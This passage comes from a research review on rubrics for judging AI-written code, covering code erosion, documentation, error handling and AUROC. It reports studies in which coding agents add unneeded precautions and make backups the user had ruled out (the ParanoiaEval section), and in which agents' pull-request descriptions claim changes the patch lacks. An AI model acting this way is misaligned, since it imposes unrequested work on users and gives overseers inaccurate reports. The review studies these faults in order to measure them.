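Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt they call anti-slop, which tells the agent to avoid oversized functions, deep nesting, needless checks and similar faults. These are the averages for the three OpenAI models in the main comparison:

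| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code that was less eroded on average than the human repositories. The headline finding that agent code is twice as eroded therefore applies to agents that weren't asked to write clean code. The instructions mostly raised initial quality, but quality still fell from checkpoint to checkpoint, except for GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 also passed about 11 fewer checkpoints, and its cost per checkpoint rose from $1.51 to $1.68. A prompt that made the agent plan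 before coding improved structure less and also lowered the pass rate.

The problem persists in newer models. In November 2026 the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page listed Claude Fable 5.1 with an erosion of 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.56, both at a very high reasoning setting. GPT-6 Sol had the highest erosion of all 34 runs, 0.79, at a medium setting. More reasoning seems to reduce erosion. Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at medium to 0.50 at very high, although it passed slightly fewer checkpoints. Verbosity is harder to compare with the original results because the page now lists 341 patterns.

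*Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark's first version, argues that the setup guarantees decline because the agents get no record of earlier decisions, almost no guidance and no human review between checkpoints. The post's author writes specifications that tell an agent which files to touch and which abstractions to reuse, and argues that without them an agent can't tell a deliberate design choice from an accident. The objection is fair in that the result only covers agents working unsupervised. But maintainers also inherit code whose authors have left, and good structure is supposed to help in that situation.

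A more serious problem is that erosion barely predicts trouble. The correlation between erosion at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next was practically zero (−0.018), and changing the cutoff or the way the formula counts length didn't help much. Erosion correlated weakly with higher cost at the next checkpoint (0.167). The number of lines was a better predictor of both pass rate (−0.212) and cost (0.502), though larger programs cost more to read whatever their structure. Sebastian (2026), in *If coding is solved, what now?*, a post from the software company Earendil, also found the change in line count a surprisingly good sign of sloppy code, but warned that it would stop working once anyone optimised for it. Eight checkpoints may be too few for bad structure to cause failures. For now, erosion measures something many engineers dislike, but we lack evidence that it makes the next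 change fail.

### AI-generated code in real projects

*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports that, in laboratory tests, ChatGPT's code was more complex than human code, and that its complexity grew more on harder tasks. Code in real projects may look quite different, because people choose, edit and review it.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found almost no such gap. They searched GitHub for comments in which developers credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and identified the function or file each comment referred to. They matched this code with human code in the same language and repository, written before the project's first visible use of AI. This gave 36,855 functions and other small units of AI code with 65,391 human counterparts, plus several thousand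 whole files.

Many structural measures showed statistically significant differences between human and AI code, but the differences were tiny. The largest in object-oriented design was 0.22 standard deviations, for how deeply C++ classes inherit from one another. In human code, 27.57% of lines were duplicated, against 14.29% in AI code. Nearly all of the gap came from copies in different files. The human dataset was about twice as large, which makes duplicates more likely, but human code still had more copies across files when Mao and colleagues kept only one matched human sample per AI sample.

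This is hard to reconcile with other evidence from real projects. Kadam cites a study of projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, which found a lasting rise in complexity and analyser warnings but only a temporary gain in speed. GitClear, which analyses code changes, found a growing share of copied lines and a shrinking share of lines that developers moved while reorganising code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) ran static analysers on code just before and just after AI-authored commits in more than 6,000 repositories. According to Kadam, most of the issues it found were code smells (signs of poor design), and many remained in the latest version.

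Part of the conflict probably comes from how Mao and colleagues matched their samples. The human code generally had to be within 20% of the AI code's length. Complexity rises with length, so if AI tools tend to write longer functions, this matching hides the difference. A study of whole projects would pick up both longer functions and the extra complexity that comes from having more code. The samples also differ, because a developer who credits ChatGPT in a comment has often pasted in one function and may have checked it carefully, which is very different from an agent building a program alone.

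Mao and colleagues also found that AI-involved commits were smaller than human ones but needed more follow-up changes over the next 30 and 90 days. However, the human samples came from periods when the projects had stopped growing or shrinking quickly, and code from such periods would need fewer changes anyway. The difference therefore isn't clear evidence of problems in the AI-involved code that the structural measures missed.

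SlopCodeBench's repositories offer a rough check on all this. In the 321 with enough commits before and after January 2024, erosion typically rose by 0.014 and verbosity by 0.002 after that date. Any effect of AI tools on established Python projects had not yet appeared as a collapse in structure.

### When more modules don't help

There is little research on whether a rubric can simply reward smaller functions, more modules and less repetition. In the review by Sun and colleagues, modularity accounts for only 1.7% of the work on the quality of generated code.

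*Revisiting the Impact of Pursuing Modularity for Code Generation* (2024) gave models an example solution before asking them to solve programming-contest problems. Across 100 examples, more modular ones were associated with slightly lower pass rates, which is evidence against the idea that modular examples help a model get the answer right. The models were small and are now old. Contest programs are also short and nobody maintains them, so the experiment can't show whether modular code is easier to change.

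The metrics can also reward pointless splitting. For example, a 36-line function with a complexity of 16 counts fully towards erosion. If someone splits it after line 18, regardless of what the code does there, the two halves might have complexities of 8 and 9. Neither exceeds 10, so they add nothing to erosion, even if they share so many variables that a reader has to follow both at once. SlopCodeBench's anti-slop prompt guards against this by listing "trivial wrappers" and "a ton of helper methods" as faults alongside oversized functions.

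Repetition can also be a reasonable choice. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library of AI models, has a verbosity of 0.451 in the SlopCodeBench comparison, slightly worse than the average for agents. Orlanski and colleagues attribute this to the code repeated across the library's separate implementations for each family of models. This separation lets a developer change one model without risking the others. By contrast, a change to where the warnings go in the `LOG_WARNING()` task should apply to all of them. A clone detector can find repeated code, but someone still has to judge whether the copies should change together.

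## Documentation: comments, names and explanations

Hugging Face's copied code is safe only while everyone who works on it knows the copies are deliberate. Developers can explain this in a comment without changing how the program runs. Documentation is text like this that explains what code does, how to use it or why someone wrote it that way.

Some documentation is part of the code. Comments are notes that the computer ignores, and a docstring is a description attached to a function, usually covering its inputs and result. Names also count, because renaming `days_overdue` to `x` throughout a program makes the code harder to understand without changing its behaviour. Documentation outside the code includes user guides, README files that introduce a project and explain how to install it, and the explanation that comes with a change, such as a pull request's description or the text around a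 snippet in a chat.

A criterion should make clear whether it grades documentation in the code or the explanation that accompanies it. Reviewers read a pull request's description when they decide whether to merge, but someone who opens the file later will probably see only the code. If one criterion covers both, a fluent description can make up for undocumented code. A documentation criterion can also end up grading other qualities. One rubric in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) grades "code explanation and clarity". Its good example is a validity check with a comment above it, and its bad example is a bare function call. The good example explains more, but it also stops on invalid data, so the pair partly illustrates error handling.

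Readability is how easily a reader can follow the code. It depends on layout, length and branching as well as documentation. The function that finds an overdue invoice is readable without comments, while a `main()` function with a complexity of 92 would be hard to follow however well it was commented.

Rubrics that mainly measure whether a patch solves the task give little weight to documentation. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) use Scale AI's four axes, none of which covers documentation, and tell the rubric writer to give extras such as changelog entries the lowest weight.

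### One function in four versions

This function computes how many seconds a program should wait before it contacts a busy server again:

```python
def retry_delay(attempt):
    delay = min(2 ** attempt, 60)
    delay += random.uniform(0, 5)
    return delay
```

The wait doubles with each failed attempt, up to 60 seconds, and then the function adds a random delay of up to five seconds. Without the random delay, programs that lost their connection to the server at the same moment would all reconnect at once and might overload it again.

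Version 1 is the code above, with no comments. Version 2 restates every line:

```python
def retry_delay(attempt):
    # Set delay to 2 to the power of attempt, at most 60
    delay = min(2 ** attempt, 60)
    # Add a random number between 0 and 5
    delay += random.uniform(0, 5)
    # Return the delay
    return delay
```

Version 3 has one comment, `# Keeps clients that failed together from retrying together`, above the random line. Version 4 has one comment at the top, `# Never waits longer than 60 seconds`, which is false because the function can return 65.

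A counting criterion rewards the share of lines that are comments. A content criterion looks at what the comments tell the reader, and here it takes three checks:

| Version | Comment lines | Gives the reason | Avoids restating code | Avoids false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No comments | 0% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Restates each line | 43% | No | No | Yes |
| 3. One reason | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
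| 4. One false comment | 20% | No | Yes | No |

Counting comments ranks the version with useless comments first and gives the helpful comment and the false one the same score. The content checks rank version 3 first, but making each check worth one point causes two problems. Version 1 gets two points despite having no comments, and version 4 ties with version 2, even though version 4's false comment can cause a bug and version 2's redundant comments only waste time.

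*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of documentation for software users, handles this with a rule called a deduction-only guardrail. Documentation loses a point for including a fabricated command but gains nothing for avoiding one. Version 1 would therefore get no credit for its silence, and version 4 would lose a point for its error.

Scoring documentation by counting comments is still common. SonarQube reports comments as a percentage of lines, and *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) treats high comment density as one of three marks of readable code. A count can at least flag a public library with no docstrings.

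### Checking that comments are true

The mistake in version 4 is visible in the function itself, but real ones can be harder to see. In Apache's commons-lang, a Java library, the docstring of `startsWithAny` wrongly said that the function treats capital and small letters the same. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASCADE* that the comparison happens several function calls deeper, so reading this one function isn't enough to find the mistake. When they asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, whether the docstring and the code disagreed, it usually answered no.

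One tool checks docstrings by running the code. An LLM writes tests from the docstring, and a failed test suggests that the docstring is wrong. The test may itself be wrong, so the LLM also writes a new version of the function from the docstring. The tool reports a mismatch only if the existing code fails a test that the new code passes. It found 13 previously unknown mismatches in open-source projects, and developers have since fixed 10 of them.

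A judge that only reads may also flag too many problems. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) ran models on 1,991 documented functions from 20 projects. With an ordinary prompt to find inconsistencies, GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91% of the functions, often because the docstring left out some detail of the code. The paper calls these omissions under-promises, and they are normal because a docstring is shorter than the code it describes. The real errors are over-promises, where the docstring describes behaviour that the code lacks, and direct mismatches, where the two contradict each other. A tool designed to report only real errors flagged 17% of the functions, and manual checks confirmed errors in 11% of all the functions. That is a minimum, because the tool will have missed some. A criterion such as "the documentation matches the code" therefore needs to exclude omissions, or most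 patches will fail it.

### What happens to scores when comments or names change

Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, edited code and watched how LLM judges' scores moved. They took 12 Java classes (units of code that bundle data with the functions that use it) from the OpenJDK project. Two came from its core library and had long docstrings, and ten came from demonstration programs. Each class appeared in four scenarios:

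- the original code
- the same code with its comments removed
- the same code with vegetable and spice names, such as "potato" and "parsley", for its variables and functions
- the same code with the faults that SonarQube reported fixed where possible

Nine models scored every version ten times, which makes 4,320 runs. The prompt asked for a readability score from 0 to 100 and an explanation of at most 450 characters. Averaged over the 12 classes, the scores of the five larger models changed as follows from the original:

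| Model | Comments removed | Names replaced | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4% | −54% | +1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −2% | −33% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | −1% | −32% | +1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | −1% | −30% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | −1% | −12% | 0% |

Removing every comment had little effect on the models' scores. Of the 108 average scores (nine models on 12 classes), more than half stayed the same, about 40 fell and nine rose. Replacing the names had a large effect on the models' scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered every class's score by 20% to 78%. SonarQube registered no change. Scores from an older readability classifier, the study's reference, hardly changed either, partly because it checks whether names are dictionary words, and the replacement name "potato" is one.

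Simões and Venson also counted themes in the models' explanations, 1,080 of them for each scenario:

| Remark | Original | Comments removed | Names replaced | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good documentation | 287 | 32 | 161 | 250 |
| Lack of documentation | 17 | 64 | 31 | 22 |
| Good readability | 1,068 | 933 | 438 | 1,021 |
| Poor readability | 105 | 99 | 561 | 133 |
| Poor names | 4 | 2 | 890 | 22 |
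| Good structure | 1,030 | 983 | 599 | 1,115 |
| Bad structure | 125 | 155 | 74 | 116 |

The models stopped praising the documentation after it was removed, but few criticised its absence and most did not change the score. Some of the score increases may be justified, since the models had criticised unprofessional comments 35 times in the original code and never after the removal.

When only the names changed, praise for structure fell by about 40%, and criticism of structure fell by a similar proportion. Because both fell, it is more likely that the models used their 450 characters on the names than that bad names lowered their opinion of the structure.

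The paper suggests that the models may understand the code well enough without comments. This is plausible, particularly because OpenJDK is public and the models had probably seen these classes in training. That familiarity would also make them poor stand-ins for a new colleague who hasn't seen the code. The experiment removed useful and useless comments together, so it can't show whether a judge would prefer version 3 of the retry function to version 2. Naming variables after vegetables is also unrealistic, no people scored the edited code, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Even so, a rubric meant to assess documentation should have a separate criterion for it, because a general readability score may barely reflect it.

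### Comments and names in generated code

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, compared human Python code with code from GPT-5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen 3.5 on 2,735 tasks. Of these, 1,735 came from LeetCode, a site for programming puzzles, and 1,000 from open-source projects. A statistical readability model gave the generated code only slightly higher scores than the human code.

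The human and generated code had different faults, though. For 1,000 of the tasks, two authors compared the human solution with the most readable generated one and labelled the faults in whichever scored lower. The human solution scored lower in 733 cases and the generated one in 267.

| Fault | Human code (733) | Generated code (267) |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient comments | 60 | 10 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |
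| Poor naming | 22 | 21 |
| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 |

People tended to leave complex code unexplained, while models tended to explain code that was already clear. Poor names were more than twice as common in the lower-scoring generated code (8% against 3%); the counts look equal only because the groups differ greatly in size. The figure for deficient comments is probably unfair to the humans, because the open-source functions all had docstrings, which the team turned into the prompts before comparing only the function bodies.

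Ye and colleagues then tested how much the prompt affects readability. They gave Claude 4.6 sixteen prompts for each of 328 short problems, adding or removing one ingredient at a time, and kept the 5,024 solutions that passed their tests. When they started from a bare task description, only adding style instructions or a list of things to avoid made the code significantly more readable. When they started from a prompt with every ingredient, only removing the function signature (its name, inputs and types) made a significant difference. Together, the ingredients explained less than 30% of the variation in readability.

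Asking the model to remove unnecessary comments can also help. In one example, a model had written three comments that described a short function step by step. After the request, it left only one, which explained that the code treats zero separately because zero has no sign.

Names look much worse in real conversations, at least when judged by a static analyser. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) examines 587,568 conversations in which ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, wrote code. Among the Python snippets in first replies, 83.4% broke Pylint's default naming rules and 32.1% lacked a function docstring. Among the Java snippets, 75.9% lacked a required comment. In Java conversations that stayed on one task for at least five turns, the share lacking a required comment fell from 78.1% to 63.4%.

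Pylint's naming rules check a name's form, such as lower case with underscores for functions and capitals for constants, so the 83.4% is not evidence that the names were hard to understand. A short script that stores its answer in `result` can break the rule on constants, while a local variable called `potato` passes. The study also doesn't show that people do better, because the human figure it cites, 27.7%, is the share of naming problems among all the style warnings in a set of notebooks, not the share of snippets with a naming problem.

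Developers complain more about the content of documentation than its form. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) gathered problems with AI-written code from commits that fixed it, shared ChatGPT conversations and 20 interviews. Only 3.6% of the cases concerned documentation, perhaps because people rarely make a commit to fix a comment. Among these, documentation was wrong, misleading or unclear 16 times, missing or incomplete 9 times and wordy twice.

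### Explanations outside the code

Readers of a user guide may never open the code, so a grader has to judge whether the guide lets them do what they came to do. Liu and colleagues split that judgment into separate checks. In one task, Helm, a tool for installing software, has been changed so that one settings file can hold several documents. Separate criteria require the guide to explain that Helm processes the documents in order, that later values override earlier ones and that nested settings merge. Liu and colleagues reject "explains multi-document values well" as too broad to test. If a patch fails a critical criterion, its score can't exceed 60 out of 100.

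The benchmark has 292 tasks, and in 87 of them the right answer is to change nothing, because needless text makes useful guidance harder to find. Seven agents were tested, using models that are no longer the newest, and the best scored 47.3 out of 100 on the 117 tasks reserved for the final test. Only 6.1% of 1,267 patches contained invented material, but 45.5% left out something readers needed to finish their task.

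The judges probably missed some wordy text. They flagged 3.2% of the patches when given a general instruction to find text with little information, and 7.6% when the prompt listed specific habits, such as redundant paraphrase. Maintainers also disagreed about length, as some wanted full coverage and others wanted a short path for the reader. Two of the authors work for Promptless, which builds documentation agents.

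A pull request's description is easier to check, because the judge can compare it with the patch. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports a serious mismatch in 1.7% of the 23,247 pull requests it scored from five coding agents. Among 432 mismatches that the researchers classified by hand, including partial ones, the most common kind (45.4%) was a description that claimed changes the patch didn't contain. Projects accepted 28.3% of the requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the rest.

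The description probably wasn't the reason for most of those rejections. More than half of the mismatched requests came from GitHub Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for an empty patch and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that many of the requests were unfinished. Their automatic score missed nearly half of the mismatches that human annotators found in a test sample.

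Other researchers measure how similar a message is to the change it describes. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents' messages for single commits were slightly more similar to the code than people's (0.72 against 0.68), while agents' summaries of whole pull requests matched the commits slightly less well (0.86 against 0.88). Measuring similarity has the same weakness as counting comments, since a message that paraphrases the patch would score well without explaining why the change was made.

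## Error handling: what the code does when something goes wrong

Error handling is the part of a program that deals with failures such as a missing file, a lost network connection or invalid input. Good error handling checks inputs before using them, catches the failures the program can do something about, and reports them. It also releases resources, such as open files, whether or not an error occurs.

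When an operation fails in Python, it raises an exception, an error signal that passes from the failing function to its caller, then to that function's caller, and so on. Code can catch the exception along the way with a `try` and `except` block (`try` and `catch` in Java). If nothing catches it, the program crashes and prints the error.

Error handling is partly a matter of correctness and partly of quality. A test can check it, for example by giving the program the path of a file that doesn't exist. But most test suites cover few failures, so code with bad error handling often passes, and only someone who reads the code will notice the problem.

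Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured the gap. They took 1,877 pull requests that coding agents wrote and 44 projects merged, ran each project's tests, and recorded which of the added lines never ran:

| Kind of added line | Never ran, Python | Never ran, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 63.1% | 16.1% |
| `if` statements | 62.5% | 13.3% |
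| Lines in try-catch blocks | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| Lines that raise an exception | 82.3% | 67.5% |

The Java figure for try-catch blocks is based on only 43 lines, and the Python projects tested little of the agents' code overall. Still, the projects tested error handling less than ordinary code in both languages. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench take their tests from real projects, so they probably also test error handling less.

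### Three versions of a configuration loader

Suppose a program checks a website every minute and emails its owner when the site goes down. The owner's address is in a configuration file in JSON, a common text format for settings. Without an address, the program only prints its results on the screen. A new user has no file yet, so a missing file is normal. This function loads the settings:

```python
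def load_config(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        return json.load(f)
```

This is the bare loader. It has no `try` block, so it crashes if the file is missing. The silent loader catches every error and returns empty settings:

```python
def load_config(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)
    except Exception:
        return {}
```

The selective loader catches only the missing file and logs a warning:

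```python
def load_config(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)
    except FileNotFoundError:
        log.warning("No settings at %s, using defaults", path)
        return {}
```

Now the owner edits the file and leaves a stray comma at the end, which JSON doesn't allow. The bare and selective loaders stop with an error that gives the line and column of the mistake. The silent loader returns empty settings, so the program keeps checking the website but has no address to send alerts to, and the owner finds out about the next outage from a customer.

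The criterion "has error handling" passes the silent and selective loaders and fails the bare one. It can't tell the best version from the worst, and it ranks the worst above a version that at least fails where someone can see it. Four narrower criteria do better:

| Criterion | Bare | Silent | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with default settings if there is no file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Names the path in a message if there is no file | Yes | No | Yes |
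| Stops with an error if the file is malformed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Closes the file even if reading fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criteria met | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The bare loader meets the second criterion because Python's own error message includes the path. All three versions meet the last criterion because `with` closes the file automatically.

Ordinary tests could check most of this, but only if someone thinks of the right inputs. All three loaders pass a test with a valid file. The silent and selective loaders also both pass a test that a missing file produces empty settings, so it takes a test with a malformed file to catch the silent one.

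The selective loader can also hide a mistake, because if the owner mistypes the path, the program still runs without sending emails, and a warning in a log is easy to overlook. A program that deletes old backups according to its settings should probably refuse to start if it can't find them. The right response to a failure depends on the program, which is a good reason to put criteria for error handling in a task-specific rubric.

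### Missing, masking and excessive handling

Error handling can go wrong in three ways. It can be missing, when the code ignores a failure that is likely to happen, as the bare loader does with a new user. It can mask a failure by catching and hiding it, as the silent loader does. It can also be excessive, when it guards against something that can't happen. For example, if the program always calls `load_config` with the same fixed path, checking that `path` is a string just adds code to read and maintain.

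A rubric that asks for more checks will reduce missing error handling but may increase the other two faults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which fault is common in the code under review, and the evidence on this has changed quickly.

### The 2025 robustness study

*Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) compared generated code with human code on 230 Java tasks from open-source projects. It used four small models from 2024 (two versions each of DeepSeekCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder) and included all functions that compiled, even if they failed their tests. On average, 43.1% of the generated functions were less robust than the human reference, 42.9% were equally robust and 14.1% were more robust. The share that was less robust ranged from 33.9% to 52.3% across the four models.

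"Less robust" has a narrow meaning here. Li and colleagues collected the basic conditions in each function, such as `x > 5`, from its `if` statements and loops. They then calculated an index:

Index = (conditions shared with the reference + extra conditions) / (conditions in the reference) − 1

Every condition in the generated code is either shared or extra, so the top of the fraction is the number of conditions in the generated code. A function is "less robust" if it has fewer distinct conditions than the human version. The index doesn't depend on what the conditions check, so a function that drops a vital check and adds a pointless one gets the same score as the human version. Some conditions, such as the one that ends a loop, also have nothing to do with errors.

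The manual part of the study is more informative. Two of the authors examined 400 functions that scored below zero, compared them with the reference code and sorted the problems into nine categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing null check | Using an object that may be `null`, Java's value for "no object" |
| Missing check for a specific value | Reading the first item of an empty array |
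| Missing range check | Using a position past the end of a list |
| Missing Boolean check | Ignoring a flag that records the program's state |
| Missing type check | Treating a value as the wrong type |
| Missing assertion | Leaving out a statement that must be true at that point |
| Missing error handling | Leaving out a try-catch block around a file operation |
| Invalid expression | Calling a method that doesn't exist in a condition |
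| Inconsistent expression | Writing `<` where the reference has `<=` |

The first four categories are all missing conditions and account for about 90% of the problems. Null checks were the most common omission. About 70% of the problems were in the first line of the function, where programmers normally check the inputs. The models often came close to writing the check. In 69% of the cases where an `if` was missing, it was among the model's three most likely continuations.

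Missing exception handling was rare mainly because only about 3% of the human functions contained a try-catch block, or around five functions for the larger Qwen model. The human code averaged about two conditions per function. Li and colleagues consider this normal, since good practice is to test for foreseeable problems with an `if` and save try-catch for the rest. Missing conditions were more frequent, but five functions are far too few to judge how well a model handles exceptions. The configuration loader does need a `try` block, because a file can disappear between a check that it exists and the attempt to open it.

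Li and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by making a model write `if` whenever the word was among its three most likely choices. With the smaller Qwen model, the average number of conditions per function rose from 1.97 to 5.40, against 2.03 in the human code, and the share of tasks solved fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. The larger DeepSeekCoder model solved slightly more tasks with the same method, so the extra conditions didn't always hurt. But an index that gives credit for every condition rewards unnecessary checks as much as necessary ones.

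### Missing checks in 2026

Newer work still finds missing checks, at least in short programs. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analyses 86,726 compilation and runtime errors from seven models in four programming languages, and links many of them to weak input handling and missing boundary checks. The dataset contains only code that failed visibly, so it wouldn't include a program like the silent loader, which suppresses errors and keeps running.

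Sometimes a model picks the right check and still gets the code wrong. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes a function that sends a request to a database and should raise a particular exception if the request fails. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, an older open model, put the check in the right place and chose the right exception, but the code didn't compile because it used names that the project doesn't define. A compiler catches that mistake immediately, so a rubric has much less need to check for it.

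Stronger models in a careful process do far better. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten Linux utilities, including `grep` and `make`, from their manuals. Agents wrote a list of features and tests before any code, a separate agent criticised the design, and a person settled whatever the manuals left unclear. They then fuzz-tested the programs, feeding them large amounts of random input to make them fail. The new versions were typically as reliable as the human-written ones and often more so. They had fewer memory errors but more hangs, in which a program never finishes.

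Utilities this well known were probably in the model's training data, although Shafique and colleagues saw no noticeable similarity between the two sets of code. Fuzz testing also mainly detects crashes and hangs, so it would miss a program that silently ignored bad input.

### Masked errors

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* reproduces real code that closely matches the silent loader. Claude Code wrote it for ArchiveBox, a tool for saving copies of web pages. The code loads a JSON file inside a `try` block followed by `except: pass`, which catches every error and does nothing. The project fixed it within hours.

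Broad exception handling of this kind was the most frequent issue in the study's 302,600 AI-authored commits. Static analysers found 41,374 cases, 8.5% of all issues and 14.9% of those in Python. The study has no human commits for comparison, so it can't show that AI tools mask errors more than people do. A broad handler can also be reasonable, as when a web server catches any error from a single request, logs it in full and goes on serving other users.

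LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that GitClear examined 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and found 47% more error masking in 2026 than in its base year. The analysis came out in June, according to Mackay's *AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?* (2026).

The 47% figure comes from company data and covers all the code in the sample, of which AI-assisted commits make up about a quarter. It measures the density of exception-catching blocks, stub methods, and safe-navigation operators, which let code such as `user?.email` return an empty value instead of raising an error when there is no user.

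Each of these can hide a failure, but each also has legitimate uses. If the count includes every catch block, as LeadDev's description suggests, it penalises both the silent and selective loaders. "Has error handling" has the same flaw, except that it rewards both. The rise shows that code now contains more of these constructs, but not how many of them hide something a maintainer would want to know.

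GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, offers a plausible explanation for why models write code that never raises an error. It is quicker than working out which inputs a function might receive. Maintainers then have to work out which error handlers are needed.

### Checks that nobody needs

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on excessive error handling. It uses 200 pairs of coding tasks built from 50 open-source projects. The two tasks in a pair differ in a single fact, which determines whether a precaution makes sense. In a quarter of the pairs, the fact is that a certain failure can't happen, for example because the language's type system already excludes the invalid input, so any guard or fallback against that failure is unnecessary.

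The team ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI on these tasks, using each company's own coding agent. When the task included evidence that a failure couldn't happen, the agents still added precautions against it in 30.2% of runs. They took the same precautions in 39.2% of runs on matching tasks without that evidence, so the evidence made only a modest difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of unneeded precautions, 12.7%, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest, 48.7%, though Opus 5 completed more tasks than the other Claude models.

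The rates across all the tasks ranged from 11.2% to 58.7%, but they include behaviour that has little to do with error handling, such as repeating tests and making backups the user had ruled out.

Tests rarely catch unneeded precautions, since 92.7% of the runs that contained one still passed. Developers did notice them when twenty rated 800 successful runs without knowing which model had produced each one. Where the failure couldn't happen, they would have accepted 45% of the runs with unneeded precautions without changes, compared with 78% of the runs without them.

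Some people blame training for this habit. In an October 2025 post that Luo and colleagues cite, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that training had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions".

Missing checks were the main fault in the small models of 2024, and the agents of 2026 often add checks that serve no purpose. The two studies measured different things, so they don't prove a trend, and a single patch can have both faults. But a criterion that simply rewards more checks is a poor fit for current agents. A general rubric needs separate criteria, for example:

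- **Missing:** The code checks data from users, files and the network where it enters the program.
- **Masking:** Every handler passes the failure on, reports it, or recovers in a way that the task allows.
- **Excessive:** No check guards against a situation that the surrounding code rules out.

A prompt for coding agents in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) suggests another criterion, that valid inputs must still work, because "a defensive check that rejects a valid case is a new bug". Tests can verify this without a judge.

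A judge can often spot error masking in the patch itself. The criteria on missing and excessive checks are harder to apply, because they depend on where the data comes from and what the rest of the program guarantees. Scale AI's judge can't see the rest of the codebase, so it would have to guess about both.

The judge in *ParanoiaEval* agreed with human labels on 96.5% of 200 runs. It could read the whole project and had an answer card for each task, which stated the decisive fact and listed the precautions that fact made unnecessary. Few rubrics for everyday code will give the judge that much information.

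## Which dimensions separate strong from weak outputs

Discrimination is how well an overall score or the score on a single dimension ranks better outputs above worse ones. A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give two patches the same grades, which doesn't help in choosing between them. Discrimination depends on the outputs as well as the rubric. For example, a check for syntax errors might separate stronger from weaker code among beginners but not among professional engineers.

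### AUROC

The usual measure of how well a score separates good outputs from bad ones is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a judge scores five patches for the SymPy crash. Two pass the tests and score 0.90 and 0.70. Three fail and score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40. That makes six pairs of one passing and one failing patch:

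| | Failing, 0.80 | Failing, 0.70 | Failing, 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passing, 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The passing patches win 4.5 of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.75 if the judge halved every score. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable patches, or whether a score of 0.8 from the judge is good.

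### Three comparisons that people confuse

People use rubric scores for different purposes, and a score that works well for one can be useless for another. A developer may use them to find which of several attempts at fixing a bug work, a company to choose the coding model that does better on average over hundreds of tasks, and a maintainer to decide which of two working patches is cleaner.

The evidence is also stronger for correctness than for cleanliness. Researchers can run tests to find out which patches work, so they can easily measure how well a rubric separates passing from failing patches. They have no comparable way to check which of two working patches is cleaner, although quality rubrics are most needed for that comparison. An AUROC calculated against test results is not direct evidence of how well a rubric judges cleanliness.

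### Criteria that nearly everything meets

A yes-or-no criterion has a simple AUROC. Let a be the share of good outputs that meet it and b the share of bad ones. A pair counts as 1 if only the good output meets the criterion and as ½ if both or neither do, which works out to:

AUROC = ½ + (a − b)/2

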